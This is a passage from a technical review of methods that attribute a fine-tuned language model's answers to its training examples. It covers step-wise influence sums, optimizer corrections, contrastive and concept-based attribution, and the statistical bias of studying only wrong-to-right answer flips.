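| Geography question, answer B | (0.2, 0.6) | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Bath question, answer A | (−0.6, −0.4) | +0.8 | 0.5 |

For the phenytoin question, the product of the gradients is 2 × (−1.0) + 1 × (−0.4) = −2.4, and multiplying by −0.5 gives 1.2. The three contributions add up to 1.5, which equals the change from −1 to 0.5. The model's answer becomes correct at the first step, wrong at the second and correct again at the third. Crediting the change to the step where the answer last flipped would single out the bath question, although the phenytoin question contributed more.

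The total also provides a check that a ranking of final influence scores does not. Anyone with both models can measure the change in the margin directly and compare it with the total. If the contributions add up to 0.4 and the margin rose by 1.5, most of the change is unexplained. A match between the two is less conclusive, because errors in individual contributions can cancel.

### Where the sum breaks down

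In the example, the margin's gradient was the same at every step, but in a neural network it changes as the parameters move, even within a step. Suppose the margin is $2a-a^2$ and a single step takes $a$ from 0 to 0.5. The gradient at the start is 2, so the formula predicts a rise of 1.0, but the margin rises by only 0.75. Over ten steps of 0.05, the formula would predict a total rise of 0.775. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the same kind of approximation to study how training on one prompt changes the response to another, and gives an error per step that grows with the square of the learning rate.

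*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) removes this error by averaging the query's gradient along the straight line between the old and new parameters, while holding the training gradient fixed. In the example, the average gradient between 0 and 0.5 is 1.5, and 1.5 × 0.5 gives the correct 0.75. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to training with momentum, to AdamW, the version of Adam in common use, and to any differentiable function of the model's output, including a margin. It approximates the average using points along each step. With 100 points, the sum reproduced every classification by three small trained networks, but with 10 it matched only 75% of the answers of a small transformer trained on modular addition.

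Momentum spreads an example's effect over later steps. With the usual setting of 0.9, only about a tenth of an example's gradient enters the update at the step that uses it, another 9% enters at the next step, and it takes seven steps for half of it to enter. The simple formula would attribute much of this delayed movement to the examples used in those later steps. Adam also scales each step according to recent gradients, so one example's contribution depends on the others. AdamW shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, which changes the margin in a way that can't be attributed to any example. Eichin and colleagues give this shrinkage a separate term.

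These corrections matter in practice. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of only about 0.11 between scores that assume plain gradient descent and the examples' true contributions under Adam. Scores corrected for Adam reached a correlation above 0.99.

Missing checkpoints are usually the larger practical obstacle, because few people save the model after every step. *Simfluence* (2023) points out that when TracIn uses only a few checkpoints, it estimates how much the query's loss would have fallen if the model had trained on the example at each checkpoint, although the actual step probably used another example. These hypothetical reductions need not add up to the real change. If only the fine-tuned model is available, the sum reduces to gradient similarity at the end of training, which again leaves out the base model. In a test on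 an image classifier, Eichin and colleagues omitted almost half of the steps and still reconstructed its predictions fairly well, but they chose which steps to keep by measuring how much each had changed the loss.

Even when the contributions sum exactly to the total change, they don't predict what would happen if an example were missing. Suppose an example appears three times in training, and each copy closes half of the remaining gap between the margin and 1. The margin goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, so the copies contribute 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Removing any one copy would lower the final margin by only 0.125, to 0.75. This is true even of the first copy, which contributed 0.5, because the other two would make up most of the loss.

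Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied methods that account for this. These methods multiply an example's original effect by a factor for every later step:

$$\prod_{t=t^*+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_tH_t)$$

Here $t^*$ is the step that used the example, $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss at step $t$. For the three copies, each later step has a factor of 0.5, so the first copy's effect is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, which is correct. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) notes that TracIn-style scores leave this factor out because it takes too much compute to calculate.

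Deng and colleagues compared the estimates with the actual effect of leaving an example out of one step and rerunning the rest of training. For Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, fine-tuned on the instruction dataset Alpaca, the rank correlation was 0.33 when the formula assumed plain gradient descent and 0.67 when it followed AdamW. With a learning rate 12 times as high, the correlations fell to 0.16 and 0.28. Errors also accumulated over the remaining steps, so estimates were best for examples near the end of training. The corrected scores of Ding and colleagues appear to do much better mainly because they measure an example's immediate effect at a step, which is easier to estimate than the effect remaining at the end of training.

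The sum therefore describes how one training run reached its result. It can show that a step on the bath question moved the margin by 0.8, but showing that the model needed the bath question requires a run without it. Eichin and colleagues tested how well their data scores predicted what models would do after training on different subsets of two image datasets. The scores did about as well as TracIn and slightly worse than TRAK, and none of the methods did well.

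### Contrasting a right answer with a wrong one

The margin's gradient is the gradient of the right answer's log-probability minus that of the wrong answer's. The margin therefore already includes the subtraction that Sindlinger and colleagues made between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, so anything that supports both answers equally cancels.

With the loss as the query, the last-layer calculation from the warfarin example gave the question about Peru's capital a positive factor whether its answer was A or B. With the margin as the query, the query's vector for A, B and "The" changes from (−0.9, 0.1, 0.8) to (−1, 1, 0), so the Peru question gets 1.0 and the version with the answer B gets −1.0. Because the entry for "The" is now zero, a balanced set of such questions would contribute nothing overall at this layer. A general preference for the letter A does not cancel, however, and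 a single geography question with the answer A can still rank highly.

The idea comes from work on errors in generated text. Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, looked for the training examples that cause a model to make things up. They subtracted each example's influence on a corrected version of the output from its influence on the faulty output. The subtraction adds little in a classifier with two labels, because raising the probability of one label must lower that of the other. But a language model can raise the probability of a right answer without lowering that of a particular wrong one, for example by taking probability from a third answer.

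To test the method, they planted errors in a collection of news summaries. In articles about London, for example, they replaced "London" in the reference summary with "Belfast" half the time, which affected 0.6% of the training data. They then fine-tuned BART, a text-generation model, and tried to trace five of its faulty summaries to the altered examples. They scored the tracing by the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent.

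| Method, London and Belfast errors | Score |
|---|---|
| TracIn | 2.1 |
| BM25 | 2.7 |
| Full method | 96.4 |
| Full method without the contrast | 17.7 |
| TracIn with the contrast and a classifier | 86.8 |

The full method has two other components. The first replaces gradient products with training. One copy of the model takes a few steps towards the corrected outputs, another takes a few towards the faulty ones, and each training example's score is the difference between the two copies' losses on it. The second is a classifier trained to tell the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest. Removing the classifier lowered the method's score to 86.5, and removing the contrast lowered it much more.

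The method also worked on errors that nobody had planted. In a model that summarised New York Times articles, 18.1% of summaries named a person who did not appear in the article. Removing 50,000 training examples chosen by the method and retraining reduced this to 5.2%. Removing 50,000 examples chosen by TracIn reduced it only to 17.9%, so the smaller dataset does not explain the improvement.

The planted errors are an easier test of whether attribution finds shared mechanisms than they seem, because the faulty and corrected summaries differ only in one place name. Once the shared text cancels, the score depends on what distinguishes "Belfast" from "London", and the altered examples all have "Belfast" in their summaries. A contrast can therefore make attribution much more accurate and still select examples for their shared words. Sindlinger and colleagues' results for reflexive pronouns show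 the same limitation, since the subtraction left only "himself" or "herself".

The choice of wrong answer determines what the contrast cancels. For a positive flip, the natural choice is the base model's answer. If that answer was a long sentence and the fine-tuned model gives a letter, the margin will again include the change of format. A better contrast would use two answers with the same format and length, though the base model may rarely write either one.

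### When an example's influence changes sign

Summing a training example's influence over the whole of training can hide opposite effects at different stages. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue for examining each stage separately. They trained a small linear network on the features of animals and plants. The network learned to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. During the first stage, training on the dog improved the network's predictions for the sparrow, because both are animals. When the network began to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog made its predictions for the sparrow worse.

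They measured this with a Bayesian influence function, which does not need the inverse Hessian. It samples many slight variations of the network around a checkpoint and records the loss of both examples in each. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, each example supports the other. Retraining without the dog produced a similar pattern over time. In another test, removing an example for only a short period had the largest effect when that period coincided with the peak in the example's measured influence.

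The same thing happens in language models. In Pythia models, opening and closing brackets each helped the models predict the other very early in training, but this effect soon reversed as the models learned to tell them apart. The influence between tokens that continue a repeated pattern began to grow after about 128 steps, peaked at about 30,000 and then declined.

Suppose an example adds 0.9 to a margin early in fine-tuning and subtracts 0.8 later. Its total of 0.1 correctly measures its net effect, but it would rank below an example that added a steady 0.2, even though it affected the answer more at either stage. Summing the contributions separately for each part of training, and reporting positive and negative terms before combining them, solves this problem when there are enough checkpoints. For a multiple-choice dataset, this might separate an early period when the model learns how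 often each letter is correct from a later one when the question's content matters. However, Lee and colleagues studied models trained from scratch, and a short fine-tuning run may not have such distinct stages.

### Replacing the answer with a concept

A margin still depends on one question and two particular answers. Concept Influence, the method of Kowal and colleagues, attributes the strength of a concept instead. It takes a fine-tuned model, a test prompt, the training examples and a direction $v$ in the activations of one layer. The direction represents a concept, such as an "evil" character, and the concept's strength on a prompt is the product of $v$ and the layer's activations. With $f_v(x')$ for this strength on test prompt $x'$, the score of a training example is

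$$I_v(z)=-\nabla f_v(x')^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

What comes out is a ranking of training examples by how much giving each one more weight would strengthen the concept on the prompt.

One test prompt asked a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B how to take revenge. The model recommended an illegally bought weapon, but its answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. To see what the most influential training examples had in common, the researchers grouped them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, most of which are inactive on any given text. Under the standard influence function, the top features concerned legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Under Concept Influence, they concerned oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, and nearly all of their influence came from the harmful half of the training set. The two methods took almost the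 same time, about 20 minutes for 1,000 examples, and the correlation between their scores was 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets.

This concerns a mechanism only in a loose sense. The concept is internal to the model, but a direction is not a circuit, and "evil" is a trait of many answers rather than a procedure for reaching one. Someone could look for a direction that represents "slower removal raises the level" and attribute that to training examples, but the result would depend on the examples used to define the direction. If those all concerned drugs, the direction might represent pharmacology instead, and the method would then find training examples about medicines.

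Concept Influence also evaluates the fine-tuned model and not the change from the base model. A cheaper approximation in the same paper comes closer to measuring the change. It runs the base model and compares the activations for the training example's answer with those for the answer that the model would have written itself:

$$v\cdot\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big]$$

where $y$ is the training answer, $y'$ the model's own, and $a$ the activations for each. If the two answers are alike, the score is near zero, since training on the example would teach the model little that is new. This makes sense as a filter for what fine-tuning could change, although it ignores how a change in one answer carries over to others.

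### Tracing an attention head to its training text

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) traces the behaviour of a single model component to training data. The component it studies most is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If the text so far contains "A B" and then another "A", the head raises the probability of "B", whatever A and B are. The method computes influence scores for training passages from the period in which the head forms. The query is a test of how well the head does its job, and the scores use only the gradients of the head's own parameters. The method then ranks the passages by how much they help the head develop.

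In Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, the highest-ranked passages were full of repetition. They included XML, LaTeX, code, database records and strings of meaningless characters. Different induction heads had many of these passages in common, but they had far fewer in common with heads that do other jobs.

Chen and colleagues then retrained the models over the same period. The heads formed later or more weakly when they ignored the gradients of the top-ranked passages, which were at most 10% of the data, and sooner when they inserted extra copies of those passages. Removing or repeating the same number of random passages made almost no difference. The models' ability to use earlier text to predict later text, a simple form of in-context learning, rose and fell with the heads.

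The researchers also had another language model describe the patterns in 2,000 top-ranked passages and write programs to generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this text raised the induction score of the four models by 10% to 16%. Since the new passages had the same structure as the originals but different content, the result supports repetition itself as the cause.

The selected passages made the heads form faster, but ordinary text would have produced them anyway. The heads eventually became about equally strong with or without the selected passages, and their scores still rose when the researchers ignored 95% of those passages during the key period.

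Of the methods here, this one comes closest to tracing a shared mechanism in the sense of a circuit, although an induction head is only one part of a circuit. An induction head also follows the same procedure across texts with no words in common. Induction heads are an unusually convenient case because they continue repetition, which is visible in the text. The use of a principle such as "slower removal raises the level" is not visible in a passage in the same way. The method also requires a known component, and nobody has identified the heads that answer questions about warfarin. Chen and colleagues retrained only small models, and only in pretraining. For larger models, with up to seven billion parameters, they computed rankings but did not retrain.

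### Attributing a summary of the model's decisions

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, dispense with the known component. They studied when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refuses a request. Their starting point was 75 sparse-autoencoder features whose activity differed between harmful and harmless prompts. They fitted a linear formula, which they call a policy, that predicts the log-probability of the words "I can't" from these features. If $X$ holds the features' activity on each test prompt and $Y$ the log-probabilities, the policy's weights are

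$$W=(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y$$

where $\lambda$ keeps the weights from becoming too large.

For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, they took one training step from the original model and measured how $X$ and $Y$ changed. Combining the two changes gives the shift in all 75 weights. For each example, this shows which features it ties more closely to refusal or to compliance, and whether it does so by changing the features' activity or the model's readiness to refuse.

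A fine-tuning example can affect answers on subjects it never mentions. The example "Compose a story about murdering a warthog", answered with a refusal, tied violent scenes more closely to refusal, as one would expect. But it also tied requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups more closely to refusal, and questions about copyright more closely to compliance.

The policy describes associations, and only roughly. On a mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common response. On a set with equal numbers of refusals and non-refusals, its accuracy was 63.9%. In most versions, the largest positive weight belonged to a feature associated with fewer refusals, which the researchers attribute to the way the regression balances its weights. A shift in a weight is therefore not good evidence of a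 change in the circuit that produces refusals.

The training examples also share wording with the measure of refusal. The researchers added "I can't provide this." to the start of every refusal in the examples and measured refusal by the probability of "I can't". A training step on such an example directly raises the probability of "I can't", whether or not the model has learned anything about harm.

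In a small retraining test, the researchers removed examples that a person reading the scores judged to mainly affect the wrong features. Accuracy on 200 prompts was 79.5% with all the examples and 84.0% after the removal, a difference of nine prompts. The original model had 85.0%. The researchers did not compare this with removing examples at random, and the removal also changed the balance between refusals and ordinary answers, so the improvement may not be due to the scores.

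Each example's score describes a single step from the starting model. For the margin, this resembles the first term of the sum. The score's advantage is that it measures a change from the model before fine-tuning, but it gives little information about the effect of an example that comes after hundreds of others.

### Measuring how much fine-tuning contributed to a response

Before looking for the responsible examples, it can help to know how much fine-tuning affected a response at all. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, propose a measure that needs both models and a prompt but no training data. A transformer builds up its internal state by adding the output of each layer in turn. At every layer, the method gives the fine-tuned model's current state to the corresponding layer of the base model as well. The base layer's output is the pretraining component, and the difference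 between the two outputs is the fine-tuning component. Adding each over all layers at the last token gives vectors $P$ and $F$, and

$$\text{TuCo}=\frac{\lVert F\rVert_1}{\lVert P\rVert_1+\lVert F\rVert_1}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of a vector's absolute entries. If these sums are 30 for $P$ and 10 for $F$, TuCo is 0.25.

Scaling the fine-tuning component changed the models' behaviour. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, for instance, enlarging it by 25% increased agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. TuCo was higher for chat prompts than for web text. It separated the two with an area under the curve of at least 0.89 in eight of nine models. TuCo fell when prompts contained jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training, and it was usually lower for jailbreaks that succeeded.

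A high TuCo value doesn't mean that fine-tuning changed the answer. Nuti and colleagues prompted Llama 2 with a series of refusals followed by a harmless question. As they added refusals, TuCo rose, but the final states of the base and fine-tuned models at first became more alike. The fine-tuned layers' computation differed more from the base model's, but less of that difference reached the output. Conversely, a small contribution can flip the answer when the margin is close to zero.

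The two components also don't fully separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. From the second layer on, the base model's layers receive a state that fine-tuning has already altered, so the pretraining component differs from what the base model would have computed from the prompt. Chat prompts alone raise TuCo, so a high value for the warfarin question could come from the question's layout as easily as from anything the model learned about drugs.

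## How studying only wrong-to-right answers distorts attribution

Studying only the questions that a model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterward can make a training example look like a cause when it had no systematic effect. When a base model and its fine-tuned version answer the same question, both can be right, both can be wrong, or the answer can change from wrong to right (a positive flip) or from right to wrong (a negative flip). Researchers who want to know what fine-tuning taught a model will naturally start with the positive flips, because on those questions it seems to have taught something. Positive flips are also easy to find, since this takes only two sets of marked answers and no probabilities.

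The terms come from research on replacing one image classifier with another. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) focuses mainly on negative flips, because updated photo software can make new mistakes on a person's old photos even if it makes fewer mistakes overall. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) calls negative flips in language models "forgetting" and positive flips "backward transfer".

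### Counting the outcomes

Suppose a base model answers 520 of 1,000 questions correctly and the fine-tuned model answers 770 correctly. The gain of 250 is the number of positive flips (wrong to right) minus the number of negative flips (right to wrong), so it doesn't determine either number. If no answer got worse, there were 250 positive flips and no negative ones. If the base model had correctly answered all 230 questions that the fine-tuned model got wrong, there were 480 positive flips and 230 negative ones. If the two models' errors were independent, the fine-tuned model would correct 77% of the base model's 480 wrong answers (about 370) and get 23% of its 520 right answers wrong (about 120).

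| Outcome | Fewest flips | Independent errors | Most flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 520 | 400 | 290 |
| Positive flip | 250 | 370 | 480 |
| Negative flip | 0 | 120 | 230 |
| Wrong both times | 230 | 110 | 0 |

Errors are not independent in practice, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Yan and colleagues trained the same network twice on the ImageNet photo collection, and each version got about 30% of the test images wrong. Independent errors would have produced negative flips on 21% of the images, but the actual rate was 6.4%, about 30% of that. This ratio ranged from 19% to 42% across their other comparisons between ordinarily trained models. In the example, a ratio of 30% would mean 36 negative flips and 286 positive ones. Starting the new classifier from the old one's parameters, as fine-tuning does, did not prevent negative flips.

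Positive flips can occur without an improvement in overall accuracy. Two larger networks that differed only in their initial parameters both reached 78.3% accuracy, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. About half of those would count as positive flips from one network to the other.

The same thing happens with language models when only the prompt changes. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) describes having one model revise another's instructions and comparing the graded answers before and after. On 49 questions about hearsay in US law, the new prompt corrected eight of GPT-4o-mini's answers and broke nine. Anyone who studied only the eight corrections would be explaining an improvement that didn't happen. In five of nine such comparisons, the number of changed answers was at least five times the net change.

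### What negative flips reveal about chance

Some flips have nothing to do with what the training examples teach. They depend on accidents, such as the order of the examples or the order of a question's options. Suppose fine-tuning has no systematic effect on a question, and with different accidents either model would get it right with probability $p$. If the accidents in the two models are independent, then

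$$P(\text{positive flip})=(1-p)\,p=P(\text{negative flip})$$

On average, chance therefore produces as many flips in one direction as in the other. If fine-tuning made no question harder, all the negative flips are due to chance, and so are about as many of the positive flips. Chance would then account for about a third of the positive flips when there are 370 positive and 120 negative, and about an eighth when there are 286 positive and 36 negative.

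Using the number of negative flips (right-to-wrong answers) to estimate the number of chance flips assumes that fine-tuning did no real harm. If it did, some negative flips have a systematic cause, and the estimate is too high.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* estimates the number of chance flips from the two accuracies alone. The estimate assumes that a model either knows the answer to a multiple-choice question or picks one of the $k$ options at random, so that there is one lucky guess for every $k-1$ wrong answers. A base model that gets 48% of four-option questions wrong must then have guessed another 16% correctly. A chance negative flip needs a lucky guess before fine-tuning and an error after it, and a chance positive flip needs the reverse. With $a_0$ and $a_1$ for the accuracy before and after, the expected share of questions is the same for both:

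$$\frac{(1-a_0)(1-a_1)}{k-1}$$

This gives $1{,}000\times 0.48\times 0.23/3$, or about 37, chance flips in each direction. Subtracting these from the counts for independent errors leaves 333 real gains and 83 real losses.

The two methods differ by the same 83 questions, which are chance flips under the first assumption and real losses under the second. The second assumption probably gives too few chance flips if models can often rule out some options. If a model always narrows four options down to two, it is effectively guessing with $k=2$, and the estimate rises to 110. But a fine-tuned model starts from the base model's parameters, so the two may make similar guesses, which would lower the number of chance flips. Neither method can identify which flips are due to chance.

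### Close calls and regression to the mean

An answer flips whenever its margin crosses zero, even if the margin barely changes. On a question with two options, a rise from −0.2 to 0.2 counts as a positive flip, although it only raises the probability of the right answer from 45% to 55%. A rise from −5 to −1 multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 55, but it isn't counted because the margin stays negative. A sample of positive flips can therefore include many small changes near zero and leave out some of the largest improvements.

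When a model only slightly prefers one answer over another, a very small change can reverse its choice. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied only failures in which the model preferred the wrong token by a margin of more than 1, partly because running the same model at lower numerical precision can shift the margin by up to about 0.5. Yan and colleagues found that classifiers tended to be relatively uncertain about the images that were negative flips, though uncertainty did not clearly separate these images from others.

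Choosing questions because the base model got them wrong also creates an apparent improvement, even if fine-tuning did nothing. This is regression to the mean, in which a measurement that was extreme partly by chance tends to be closer to the average next time. Suppose fine-tuning has no effect on a certain group of questions, and chance alone sets each model's margin independently to +1 or −1 with equal probability. Half of the questions on which the base model's margin is −1 will have a margin of +1 after fine-tuning, so the average for those questions rises from −1 to 0. Among the positive flips alone, the margin rises by 2, but it falls by 2 among the negative flips, and the average change over all the questions is zero.

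A base model's margin on a fixed prompt isn't random, but it may depend on incidental details, such as the order of the options. A different order might have reversed the answer, and fine-tuning can change how the order affects the model's answer without teaching the model anything about the question.

An answer that flips from wrong to right by chance still has causes within its own training run, and some training example will still rank first in the attribution. With a different random seed, the answer might not flip, or another example might rank first. If the top example shares a mechanism with the question, a reader may assume that the mechanism explains the flip.

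### Why training examples look helpful on positive flips

For a positive flip, the training steps' total contribution is the final margin minus the base margin, which is positive by definition. Training examples will therefore look more helpful on positive flips than on other questions, whatever the examples contain.

Suppose a fine-tuning set has five examples. For any question, each example is equally likely to add 1 to the margin or subtract 1, regardless of what the example is about. The base model's margin is always −2, so an answer flips only if at least four of the five examples help, which happens in 6 of the 32 possible combinations. In those six, the examples help 25 times out of 30, or 83% of the time, compared with half the time over all 32.

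If one of the five is the bath question, it will appear to have helped with 83% of the positive flips among questions about drug levels, even though it has no tendency to help. But the chess question about the patient coach would also score 83%, so comparing the two would show that the shared mechanism had made no difference.

With thousands of training examples, this effect on each one is much smaller. However, people usually read only the top of a ranking, which lists the examples that contributed most to the answer, so they rarely see the ones that worked against it. Some studies leave those out altogether. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) scores fine-tuning examples by how much they raise the probability of correct answers to a set of problems, and considers only those with a positive effect. This suits its aim of finding data that improves performance.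 Examples with negative scores also matter for explaining an answer, because it may change from wrong to right even though most of the examples that share its mechanism made the right answer less likely.

### The answers that a sample of gains leaves out

A training example can share a mechanism with a question and still mislead the model. Suppose the fine-tuning set contains many questions like the one about phenytoin, in which a drug's level rises because something blocks the enzyme that clears it. A test question then asks how a doctor should adjust a patient's warfarin dose when the enzyme that clears warfarin is blocked, with the options (A) raise it and (B) lower it. The same mechanism makes B correct, but a model that has learned to associate blocked enzymes with the word "rises" may switch from B to A. The training examples that share the question's mechanism would then have caused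 a negative flip, which a study of only positive flips would leave out.

The fine-tuning set may contain dozens of examples that share a question's mechanism, yet the model may get that question wrong both before and after fine-tuning. Leaving out such questions makes shared mechanisms look more effective than they are.

The same omission makes the match rate impossible to interpret. Suppose raters find a mechanism match among the top-ranked examples for 60% of the positive flips. To interpret that figure, we also need the match rate for the answers that stayed wrong. If errors are independent, 370 of the base model's 480 wrong answers flip and 110 do not. If 60% of both groups have a match, that makes 222 flips and 66 answers that stayed wrong. The flip rate is then 77% both with a match (222 of 288) and without one (148 of 192), so matches are not associated with improvement. If only 30%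 of the answers that stayed wrong have a match, the flip rates are 87% with a match and 66% without one, so matches are at least associated with improvement.

For this comparison, the other group must contain only questions that the base model got wrong, since a right answer can't become a positive flip. The questions it got right allow a second comparison, between answers that became wrong and those that stayed right. This could show whether mechanism matches also do harm.

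### How published studies chose their cases

No published study appears to have attributed a set of wrong-to-right answers to training examples and then rated the top-ranked examples as mechanism or wording matches. The closest is *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (2025), which attributes changes in both directions. It fine-tunes a model for ten passes through LIMO, a small set of maths problems with worked solutions, and tests it before and after on the MATH500 benchmark. The study uses the problems the model solved only after fine-tuning as one set of queries and those it solved only before as another. It bases the influence scores on the loss on a written solution, then combines each training example's scores over the two sets to estimate whether the example tends to push the model towards correct or incorrect solutions.

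Including the negative flips is clearly better than studying gains alone, because it can reveal harmful examples. But without the problems whose outcome stayed the same, we can't tell from the scores whether an example helps more with the flipped problems than with any others. If most of the flips happened by chance, the two sets would contain much the same kinds of problem, and the difference between an example's scores on them would be mostly noise. Fine-tuning again with another seed would show how many problems end up in the same set. The scores are meant to rank training data by usefulness, and for that it doesn't matter whether an example shares a mechanism with the problems or only their wording.

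Sindlinger and colleagues similarly kept only the queries that the model trained with the relevant sentences got right and the model trained without them got wrong. The table gives all four outcomes for several of their tests. Common Corpus is a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text.

| Test | Right only with the sentences | Right only without them | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
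| Facts, Common Corpus | 52 | 30 | 61 | 458 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 261 | 158 | 398 | 2,404 |
| Reflexives, smallest training set | 276 | 312 | 305 | 107 |
| Reflexives, largest training set | 354 | 103 | 396 | 147 |
| Word order after "which", largest | 191 | 49 | 396 | 364 |
| "There" with a quantifier, largest | 69 | 1 | 912 | 18 |
| Negative polarity items, largest | 33 | 1 | 53 | 13 |

The first two columns correspond to positive and negative flips. For the last two properties, almost no queries flipped in the opposite direction, so the selected queries very probably did depend on the removed sentences. The evidence is much weaker for facts. If the 30 reversals in Common Corpus were all due to chance, a similar number of the 52 selected facts would be too, leaving only about 22 that the model learned from those sentences. This may be an underestimate, because removing competing answers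 probably caused some of the reversals.

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks whether the difference between two such columns is larger than chance would explain. With $n_+$ and $n_-$ for the two numbers, it calculates

$$\frac{(n_+-n_-)^2}{n_++n_-}$$

If the two models didn't really differ, the test result would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The result is 5.9 for the facts in Common Corpus and 25.3 for those in Wikipedia, so the two models probably do differ in both cases. It is only 2.2 for reflexives with the smallest training set. But the test takes the two models as fixed, so it can't separate the effect of the removed sentences from variation between training runs.

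With the smallest training set, accuracy on reflexives was 3.6 percentage points lower when the set included the reflexive sentences than when it didn't. Under the selection rule, 276 queries still counted as attributable to those sentences. Influence scores also recovered the sentences more reliably with smaller training sets than with the largest. A high recovery rate therefore doesn't confirm that the model learned to answer the selected queries from the recovered sentences.

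Sindlinger and colleagues included two useful controls. They repeated the analysis with stricter definitions of learning, which required margins of up to 5, and compared learned queries with queries that did not count as learned. The scores recovered the relevant sentences more often for the learned queries under almost every definition. For three of the four grammatical properties, the gap was largest when the full model had to be right by a wide margin and the other model only had to be wrong, possibly because the stricter definition removed chance flips. For reflexives and word order after "which", the gaps were fairly small, so high scores for the relevant sentences were nearly as common when the model had not learned the answer from them.

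Tan and colleagues trace wrong answers to words in the prompt rather than to training data, but their study shows what can happen when researchers select failures and follow them over time. They identified instructions that a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model failed to follow after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, then measured its preference for the wrong token at later checkpoints, up to the final stage of reinforcement learning. On average, this preference steadily weakened, and they conclude that training progressively corrects failures.

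Some of this decline would be likely even without further learning, because every case began as a clear failure. The influence of the words in the prompt changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, immediately after the selection, when regression to the mean would have its largest effect. Regression to the mean is a weaker explanation for a second large change, between steps 8,000 and 10,000. The researchers did not also follow a group of early successes, which would have helped to separate the effect of learning from regression to the mean. If the model's preference for the right token had weakened in that group at the same time, regression to the mean would probably account for much of the early change.

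Tan and colleagues divided failures into corrected and uncorrected ones when they compared models of different sizes. In the corrected cases, every part of the prompt favoured the right token on average. But their method divides the model's preference for the right token over the wrong one among the words of the prompt, and a case counts as corrected if the total favours the right token. The overall result, at least, is therefore close to true by definition. They also kept only 17% to 41% of the failures on each benchmark, mainly because changing a single token had to be enough to put the model back on a correct path. Failures that build up over many steps would rarely pass this filter.

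*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared a correct and an incorrect answer from a model that answers questions about images, tracing each to its most influential training examples. These examples and the concepts they shared with the answer matched the relevant part of the image when the answer was correct, and something conspicuous associated with the mistake when it was incorrect. The comparison illustrates how the method works, but it involves only two questions, which differ in much more than whether the model got them right. The people interpreting the examples also knew which answer was correct. Without the model's answers from before fine-tuning, the comparison cannot show whether training changed either answer.

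### When selecting flips is reasonable

The main argument for studying only wrong-to-right answers is that attribution needs a change to explain. In Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia test, for example, both models got 398 of the facts right. An influence method may well be right not to rank the removed sentences highly for those facts, so it would be unfair to count this as a failure. Selection also reduces the time spent rating examples. At ten examples per question, raters would have to read 10,000 pairs for 1,000 questions but only 500 for 50 wrong-to-right answers.

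This is a good reason to concentrate on answers that changed, but negative flips and large movements in the margin that don't cross zero are changes too. Which questions a study needs depends mostly on the claim it is meant to support. Showing that the phenytoin question contributed to one particular flip may require retraining the model, but it doesn't require a sample of other questions. To show that fine-tuning improves answers through shared mechanisms, a study has to explain why some questions improved and others didn't, so it needs both kinds.

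### Choosing cases without building in the result

A simple remedy is to sample from all four groups, for example 50 questions from each, and hide each question's group from the raters. Because the groups differ in size, any overall figure needs weights. If errors were independent, each sampled wrong-to-right answer would represent 7.4 questions and each answer that stayed wrong would represent 2.2.

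Measuring the change in margin instead of counting flips removes the arbitrary cutoff at zero. The analysis can then include every question and test whether margins rise more for questions with mechanism matches in the fine-tuning set. Regression to the mean is still a problem, because the lowest base margins will tend to rise anyway. One solution is to measure each base margin twice, with the options in a different order each time. Researchers can then use the first measurement to choose or group questions and the second to calculate the change. For example, if chance alone makes each measurement +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, questions that measured −1 the first time will average 0 the second time, so the false improvement disappears.

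Matched controls make the comparison between groups fairer. For a positive flip with a base margin of −0.8, the control could be a question that stayed wrong, with the same answer format and correct letter, and a similar base margin and vocabulary overlap with the fine-tuning set. If positive flips still have more mechanism matches than their controls, wording and closeness to the boundary are unlikely explanations. Matching should use only features that fine-tuning could not have changed. Matching on final margin would be a poor choice because fine-tuning helps determine it.

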